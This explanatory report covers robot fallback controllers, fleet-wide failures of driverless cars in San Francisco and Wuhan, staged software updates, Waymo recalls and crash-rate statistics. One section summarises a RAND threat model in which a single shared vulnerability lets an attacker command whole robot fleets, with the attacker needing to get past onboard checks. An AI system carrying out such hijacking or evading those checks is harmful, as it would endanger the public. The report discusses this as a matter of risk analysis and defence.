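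The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. If all that controller can do is brake, the latest moment is when $d$ equals $vt + v^2/2a$, and a switch after that only softens the crash. For more complicated robots, engineers have to calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the tightness of this calculation limits how permissive Simplex can be. If the estimate is too cautious, the monitor switches to the simple controller unnecessarily. The paper also notes that filters can make commands jitter.

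### Where should the robot end up?

A simple controller needs somewhere safe to take the robot. The rover could stop in its corridor for as long as necessary, but few robots in public places can safely do the same. A good fallback state is one the robot can reach with whatever still works and stay in until help arrives.

**A car** can stop almost anywhere, and stopping removes most of the energy from a possible crash. But a stopped car may block a junction or an ambulance, or be hit from behind. Pulling over is usually better, but it requires working sensors, working steering and a free space at the roadside. A car that has lost its sensors may only be able to brake in its lane. This is perhaps acceptable if it happens rarely and to one car at a time, but much less so when many cars do it at once, as they did in San Francisco and Wuhan.

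**A drone** in flight cannot stay still with its motors off. A multicopter can hover only while its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. PX4 therefore ranks its fallback actions by severity: hold position, return, land, stop the motors, and finally flight termination, which can release a parachute. If two faults trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. The milder actions depend on more of the equipment working. If the position estimate is too poor for the drone to fly home, PX4 tries to land it. If there is no usable estimate at all, the drone simply descends. In either case, it may come down on a road or in a crowd.

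Such a fallback can also be missing without anyone noticing. PX4 can send a drone home when the remaining battery time falls to the time needed to fly back. For some types of battery, this works only if the owner has entered the battery's capacity, and that setting is blank by default. Without an estimate of the remaining time, the function never triggers and gives no warning, leaving only a cruder check on the battery level.

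**A surgical robot** that freezes may leave an instrument inside a patient whose breathing keeps moving the tissue around it. Letting go may not be safer, because opening an instrument that is clamping a blood vessel could cause serious bleeding, and withdrawing it automatically could tear tissue it is holding. Holding still is probably the least bad thing the robot can do on its own, but only for a moment. Someone in the room must be able to free the instrument by hand and finish the operation without the robot, even when the surgeon is operating remotely.

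## How can one fault stop or mislead a whole fleet?

In San Francisco and Wuhan, many driverless cars stopped in the road at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several robots fail together because they share a component, a service or an assumption. Robots that act on data from the cloud share a lot, since they may all run the same model weights, use the same map and wait for the same staff.

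### Independent faults and shared faults

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that run around the clock, and each fails independently once in 10,000 hours on average. One robot then fails about every 10 hours, so a repair crew that needs an hour per robot can easily keep up.

Now suppose the robots themselves never fail, but all of them depend on a server that fails once in 10,000 hours. The average number of robot failures is the same, but nothing happens for about 14 months, and then all 1,000 robots fail together. If each needs a visit, the same crew will be busy for six weeks.

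Independent faults almost never coincide on anything like that scale. In the first fleet, two or more robots fail within the same hour about once every nine days, and the chance of ten or more failing in a given hour is about 1 in 40 quadrillion. An engineer who wrongly assumes that faults are independent will therefore conclude that a fleet-wide failure is practically impossible.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. A simple model assumes that a share $\beta$ of each robot's failures comes from a cause that affects every robot. If each of $N$ robots fails at a rate $\lambda$, then

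$$\text{single failures} = N(1-\beta)\lambda, \qquad \text{fleet-wide failures} = \beta\lambda$$

Raising $\beta$ from 1% to 10% changes the time between single failures only from 10.1 to 11.1 hours, but it cuts the time between fleet-wide failures from 114 years to 11.4 years. The two fleets look nearly identical from day to day, so the company can learn little about the risk of a fleet-wide failure from several years of good maintenance records.

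A shared fault can also mislead robots without stopping them. If a shared map gives a speed limit of 50 on a street where the limit is 30, every car that relies on the map will drive too fast there, and none will report a fault. A company that checks for problems by comparing its cars with each other will miss this one, because they all make the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car first sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

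Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the other cars by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

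The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first public account. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, over three-quarters of the crossings would have gone without a long stop. The real share is probably higher, since Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars caused serious disruption even though most crossings went well.

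SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including that of the fire, police and emergency departments. It counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stuck Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city believes the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

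The table combines the two filings with the utility's own start time for the outage, which Smart Cities Dive reports.

| Time | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | The utility's "significant outage" begins | Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
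| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
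| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars | SFMTA |

The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't say in its answer. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The only known delays are therefore those that city staff happened to record. Waymo also declined at the hearing to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, and the nationwide figure of about 70 staff for 3,000 cars doesn't show how many staff were available that evening.

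The hotline for emergency services was overloaded as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency number received about 40% more calls than on an average day, so the city could hardly spare dispatchers to wait on the phone. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

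### Whose account fits the evidence?

Waymo told the commission in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue the new rules needed to address. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city had records of at least four. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said her colleagues were turning into "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

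By the March hearing, Waymo had become more apologetic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo manager as saying "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard".

Koopman, the safety specialist, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as it started. He was also worried about an earthquake, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him saying that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle one.

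Koopman's diagnosis fits both filings. He also seems right that Waymo acted late. It suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged, and dispatchers had been calling for about two hours before the surge. But an earlier suspension would have helped only if it had come well before the surge. Suspending service stops new rides but leaves the cars on the street, and a car driving to a depot still has to cross dark junctions. That may be why the two worst hours came after the suspension.

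### How the queue grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it gets per minute, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 80 minutes on average, or 10 requests a minute in total, and staff can answer 16 a minute. If the cars ask independently, more than 16 requests arrive in only about 3% of minutes, and the chance of 40 or more in a given minute is below one in a trillion. Because few cars need help at once, one person can normally serve dozens of them, and the company appears to have plenty of staff.

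Then the power fails, and each car asks every 20 minutes instead. Now 40 requests arrive every minute. If $a$ is the number that arrive per minute and $s$ the number that staff can answer, the queue after $t$ minutes and the wait for the last car in it are

$$Q = (a - s)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{Q}{s}$$

After 10 minutes, 240 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. If the power came back then and requests fell to 10 a minute again, the queue would shrink by 6 cars a minute and take 40 minutes to clear.

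The formula overstates the growth because it ignores that a car already waiting sends no new request. With this correction, about 190 cars are waiting after 10 minutes. If the power stays off, the queue levels off at 480 cars, still more than half the fleet, with a wait of half an hour.

Stuck cars can also delay each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The second car in a line cannot use permission to cross until the first one moves, so staff who answer requests strictly in order of arrival may waste many of their answers. Smith warned that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would.

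A company can add staff or reduce requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, eight people can give 16 answers a minute. Giving 40 would take 20 people, and the extra 12 would have little to do on nearly every other day of the year. Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that meet a dark signal there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In the example, cutting requests by three-quarters would bring them back to 10 a minute, so no lasting queue would form. Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests, and SFCTA mentions extra training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

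The blackout mark is itself data that the whole fleet receives, so it removes a human check from every car in the region at once. If the software misjudges a certain type of dark junction, there may be nobody to correct it. The mark is probably still worth using, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without a long stop.

The new mark covers only dark traffic lights, but many other conditions can affect a whole fleet at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This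 time Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), which is closer to what Koopman had asked for.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Unlike the trouble in San Francisco, which began outside the company, the trouble in Wuhan, China, seems to have begun inside Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

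A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026) puts Baidu's fleet in the city at about 1,000 robotaxis, so roughly a tenth of it failed. Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

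One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his trip took nearly two hours instead of about 20 minutes. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. He said the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded.

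Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One got through within seconds, heard there was a network fault, and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system cut him off each time he pressed the button and he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service by phone, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

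### What caused it?

Police said they suspected a system failure, and on 2 April a city transport official promised that the findings would be made public. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. No official explanation seems to have appeared since.

The most popular explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered this more likely than a failure of the driving software. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents it as fact but names no source.

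There is some evidence that the cars lost their connection to the servers. Many stopped at about the same time, and both a recorded message and an employee blamed the network. Lu's car could still drive once somebody or something responded, so its motors and steering had not failed. But the screen in one car reported a fault in the driving system, and a lost connection would not by itself explain why about nine-tenths of the fleet did not stop. Perhaps many of those cars were parked, or used another server or mobile network. A bad update that had reached only some of the cars, or a server that sent wrong data, would fit the reports about as well as a lost connection.

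The cause of a fleet failure should be judged with caution, because people on the street can't tell whether the cars have lost their connection or are waiting for overloaded support staff. Two days after the San Francisco power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Waymo later said that the cars' requests for help did arrive, but there were too few people to answer them.

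If the cars did stop because they had lost a server, they need a better way to continue without one. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. According to ifeng, a draft mandatory Chinese standard finished in June 2026 requires the onboard system to handle a poor connection or a loss of remote assistance by itself. That rule would be sensible whatever happened in Wuhan, so it isn't evidence of what investigators found.

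### The permit freeze

The stoppage soon affected companies that had nothing to do with it. Three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed insiders cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). No company could add cars to its fleet, start a new trial or expand to another city, though existing services elsewhere continued.

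After the industry review ended in late June, some cities gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, a competitor of Baidu, for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The freeze had lasted about three months.

Baidu's own recovery in Wuhan took longer. The fault stopped cars for about two hours, but it was still disrupting the business eight months later. By early August people could again book Baidu's cars in three districts, mostly away from the busy centre, though some users found none available. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of its commercial service.

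### Releasing updates in stages

The usual protection against a bad update is to install each new version on a few robots first and wait. If a new version stops every car that runs it within minutes, 10 cars stop instead of 1,000. This takes little effort and is very effective against obvious faults.

It works much less well for rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in $m$ vehicle-hours, the chance that $n$ vehicles reveal it in $T$ hours each is

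$$P = 1 - e^{-nT/m}$$

If a company tests an update on 10 of its 1,000 vehicles for 100 hours each, it has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 vehicle-hours. For a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 vehicle-hours, which is 125 days of non-stop driving for 10 vehicles, or 12.5 days for 100. If the fault doesn't appear in the trial and the company releases the update to all 1,000 vehicles, the first failure will come after about 10 hours of driving on average.

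Some faults depend on the size of the fleet, so a small trial cannot reveal them. In the queue example, ten cars in a power cut would send one request every two minutes, and staff would answer each immediately. Similarly, Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. To find this kind of problem, a company has to send its help desk many simulated requests at once, or hold a joint exercise like the one San Francisco asked for.

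A trial also can't show how the new version copes with a power cut if none happens during the trial. A company can reduce this risk by leaving part of the fleet on the old version for longer. If it operates in many cities, it could also update one city at a time. Waymo, for example, had reached 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Both approaches mean maintaining two versions at once, which is more work, and the versions may still share an old fault, a map or a help desk.

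### The same channel delivers repairs

The strongest counterargument is that a shared channel also spreads repairs. The rare fault in the last example would cause about 876 failures a year in 1,000 vehicles that run non-stop, but only about 24 if engineers found the cause and repaired every vehicle within ten days. No company could retrain 1,000 human drivers so quickly or consistently. Three days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was already sending its fleet an update about dark traffic signals.

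For ordinary faults, this advantage probably outweighs the added risk, but it helps much less once a fleet has stopped. Waymo's update prepared the cars for the next power cut but came too late for the ambulance. If the Wuhan cars did lose their connection, no repair could have reached them until it was restored. Sending a repair to every robot at once also means skipping the small-group trial that a staged release provides. Companies therefore have to decide each time whether the known fault is worse than any the repair might introduce.

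### Could one fault turn a fleet against people?

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) make a more alarming argument about weaknesses that robots share in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND that is mainly about hostile use. They argue that many of the millions of robots already in use may have the same vulnerability, and the number of robots is growing. Somebody who exploited that vulnerability could send all of the affected robots malicious instructions, and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) would let the robots carry out those instructions skilfully without further guidance. They write that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A model that many robots share would be one such vulnerability.

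The examples range from deliberate traffic jams to an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which driverless vehicles block the highways and keep emergency services away. Vermeer and colleagues still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

The incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan support part of this argument. Hundreds of cars following the same rule unintentionally obstructed ambulances and fire crews, so an attacker who could trigger the same behaviour could cause a dangerous traffic jam without artificial general intelligence. The shared password on Yarbo's lawnmowers is even closer to the paper's scenario, because it gave one person access to thousands of machines.

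The two stoppages are much weaker evidence about a coordinated attack. Making a car stop is easy because its software is designed to stop when the situation is unclear. To make hundreds of cars drive to chosen places and do damage, an attacker would need lasting control over their steering and would have to get past any onboard checks they could not switch off. The failures also varied from car to car. Most of the Wuhan fleet did not stop, and nearly all the stopped cars in San Francisco later drove on by themselves. Robots with identical software can behave differently because each is in a different place and receives different observations.

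Vermeer and colleagues recommend that designers favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. This limits what a hijacked robot can do, and it might also mean that fewer robots share the same software. It would not have helped in San Francisco, where the robots were cars that could only drive. Such cars can still block a street, and how many do so at once depends mostly on what they share.

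## How does this go wrong in driverless cars?

The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan caused trouble by stopping. Waymo had several other problems in 2025 and 2026 because its cars kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed away. They passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks.

### What the car decides and what it receives

A driverless car makes its second-by-second decisions onboard. Its software detects objects, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and controls the steering and brakes.

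The car's outside inputs are road maps, notices of planned closures, orders to avoid certain areas, software updates, and advice from remote assistance staff. The maps, notices and orders mostly affect whether the car reaches a difficult place, while the onboard software mostly determines what it does there.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Five months later its cars began driving into work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo to the American road safety regulator, describes 13 such entries:

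- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp and into roadworks planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.
- In the Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

According to the filing, the Bay Area entries happened because the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The filing does not specify which reason applied to which car. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and sent them new software that recognises work zones better, ranks them above other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported on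 the return in late July.

The repair did not last. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

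The two sets of figures include 24 entries in total, and at least 15 of them happened on three days. Human drivers misread cones too, but they don't share software, so seven of them would be unlikely to make the same mistake in one area on one day unless the cones were badly placed.

### California's order

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from every freeway in the state. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two events the DMV cited. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280.

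In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash further ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down because an officer was swerving in front of him. A Waymo robotaxi at a traffic break briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until an officer blocked it.

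The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", arguing that cars kept entering places where people were working despite Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the Route 101 event caused no collision or injury, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

None of the 11 entries in the autumn led to a collision, but so few entries can't rule out a collision rate of almost one in four. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars are good at avoiding people and objects they can see. But a road worker who believes a lane is closed may step into it without looking, and the DMV did not have to wait for that to happen before acting.

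The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, and it applies only in California. Waymo nevertheless paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo is still running tests with a trained specialist at the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, the company has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Neither side has given a date.

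On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo still had no permanent remedy at the end of November, so for now the cars stay off freeways.

The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision that led to it. A car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that a signal to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished sending out the update for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

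### Was the connected data at fault?

In its filings, Waymo does not attribute any of these events to a lost connection, a late reply or tampering. Nearly all of the fault seems to lie in the driving software, though outside data contributed in some cases.

The Phoenix entries involved both kinds of failure. The roadworks were planned, so a complete and current closure notice could have kept the cars away from those ramps. The cars also missed the signs. Waymo's June remedy addressed both failures, with operational changes for identifying planned work zones as well as new software. It also made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered a work zone.

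In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones, and a better map would have helped only by keeping them off that stretch of road. No map could have included the traffic break, because police start one without notice. Remembering the hidden officer's instruction is also a problem for the onboard software, which has to retain the instruction after the officer disappears from view.

Floods show how outside data can make up for a weakness in the driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April 2026. The software could slow for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), and the first remedy was to change the maps and restrict driving in bad weather. The cars then met less water but were no better at judging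 it, and in November some still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

Closure notices have the same limitation. Suppose, with invented figures, that notices cover 90% of closures and that a car recognises 99% of the others by itself. If the two are independent, the car enters

$$(1 - 0.90)(1 - 0.99) = 0.001$$

or one closure in a thousand. If the notices stop arriving, this rises to one in a hundred. Good notices also hide the weakness behind them, because a car that seldom meets an unannounced closure produces little evidence of how well it would cope with one. Crews start late and move cones during the night, so even an accurate notice can be wrong by the time a car arrives. For these reasons, a company should probably test its cars with the notices switched off before it counts on them as a second layer of protection.

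### An update that made cars brake

In October 2021 Tesla sent a new test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to selected customers. Despite the name, it was a driver-assistance system, and the driver remained responsible. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked hard for no reason.

In its recall filing for 11,704 cars, Tesla traced the fault to the two computer chips that run the software. When a car woke from a low-power state, communication between the chips could fail. The neural networks that process the camera images then ran less regularly and could give wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. A car ahead might seem to be approaching when it wasn't, which triggered the emergency braking.

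Tesla withdrew the release, switched off emergency braking in some affected cars as a stopgap, and sent out a corrected version about a day later. By the end of the month almost every affected car had it, and Tesla knew of no crashes. The repair was impressively fast, though the stopgap removed a protection that drivers might have needed. It helped that the fault was obvious, because each car had a driver who would notice sudden braking.

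### An update that made cars pass school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how Waymo's school-bus fault arose. The company's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

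The two features now interacted badly. A car would stop or slow for a school bus with flashing red lights, as the law requires. The software would then wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on while children might still be crossing. The courtesy feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed, so testing either feature alone could easily have missed it.

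| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then passes it; later identified as the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
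| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. The last citation dates from 14 November, three days before every car had the fix. Violations continued after the fix, so this is not a good example of a fleet repaired quickly through its shared connection.

Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing school buses illegally after updates meant to prevent it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", and describes a car that moved while a student was still in the road. In November 2026, a year after the fix, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the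 remedy.

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, but this does not prove that the original fault survived. A car can also pass a bus because it detects the lights too late or misjudges which lanes must stop, and repairing the courtesy feature would fix neither problem. The fleet also grew, so even an unchanged rate per mile would produce more violations. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to know how often the cars met stopped buses before and after the update, and how the software classified each situation. Whatever the cause, the violations still put children at risk.

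### How often do driverless cars crash?

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars, when driving without a person at the wheel, have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Because these figures come from the company, it matters how such comparisons are made.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million Waymo miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that American rules require and divided them by the company's mileage. For the human rates, they used crash records and traffic estimates from the areas where Waymo operates, matched by road and vehicle type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions per mile than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. It had 91% fewer junction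 crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

Estimates for the worst crashes are much less precise because so few happen. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and driverless cars had two, the reduction would be 85%, but the 95% interval from chance alone would be about 44% to 98%.

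Insurance claims are a partial cross-check. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those expected of human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against drivers of recent cars, many of which brake automatically in an emergency.

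These studies have weaknesses. Waymo employees took part in both. Police never hear of many crashes involving human drivers, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and too high an estimate would make the driverless cars look safer by comparison than they are. The average human crash rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and some critics think a careful, sober driver is the fairer standard. Both studies end before Waymo offered public freeway rides or released the software that drove its cars past school buses, so they offer almost no evidence on either problem.

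Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. If the human injury rate behind the 82% figure were half as high, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer such crashes. But deaths are so rare that proving a difference in death rates takes far more miles.

### Fewer crashes and new failures

A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on average because a computer does not drink, get tired or look at a phone, which removes a large share of ordinary crashes. But it can still do worse in particular situations, since it may misread one that most drivers understand at once. Hogan attributes this to driving being partly social, since people wave each other through and improvise when the normal rules break down.

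An average can hide such a weakness almost completely. Let $s$ be the share of miles that a car drives in a difficult situation. Let $b$ be its crash rate there compared with a person's, and $a$ the same comparison everywhere else. If people crash equally often per mile in both, the overall comparison is

$$R = (1-s)\,a + s\,b$$

Suppose the car has 82% fewer crashes than a person in ordinary driving, so $a$ is 0.18. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes through roadworks, where the car is 100 times as likely to crash. Then

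$$R = 0.9999 \times 0.18 + 0.0001 \times 100 \approx 0.19$$

The car still has 81% fewer crashes overall, and nobody could tell that from 82% in real data. The crash rate doesn't include near-misses. It also doesn't include the 11 times cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, because no car hit anything.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the example, most people on the road are safer, but road workers are in much more danger. That is a good reason for a regulator to restrict one kind of driving, as California did, without banning the cars.

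A serious argument against the restriction is that someone who can't take a driverless car on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead, who might be more likely to crash. Whether the order prevents more harm than it causes depends on how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways compared with people. Waymo had offered public freeway rides there for only about a year, with interruptions, so the evidence on serious crashes is probably limited. The DMV's choice seems reasonable for a short period, but it will become harder to defend if the ban lasts for years and good freeway data shows that Waymo's cars are clearly safer.

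### Recalls without a garage

Waymo's recalls consist mainly of a software update and a public filing, sometimes with a limit on where the cars may go. The word "recall" suggests a trip to a garage, but Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do | When the fix came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Release of November 2024 |
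| December 2025 | 3,067 | Pass stopped school buses | 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drive into standing water | Operating limits first, from 20 April |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway work zones | 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes | No permanent fix by 30 November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandle hand signals at junctions | Completed 6 November 2026 |

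In three of the six cases, Waymo had finished the software update before it filed the recall. The gap was longest in the oldest case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 but covers software older than a November 2024 release, so the public record came six months after the repair. In June 2026, Waymo filed a recall before it had finished the update. In the first version of that filing, according to NHTSA, Waymo promised software improvements without giving a date, and it added the details in July.

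American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official has to approve a software release before it reaches the road. Once a maker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to file a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. NHTSA can request more information, investigate, and seek a recall that the maker does not want. It can also check whether a remedy worked, as it is now doing with the school buses.

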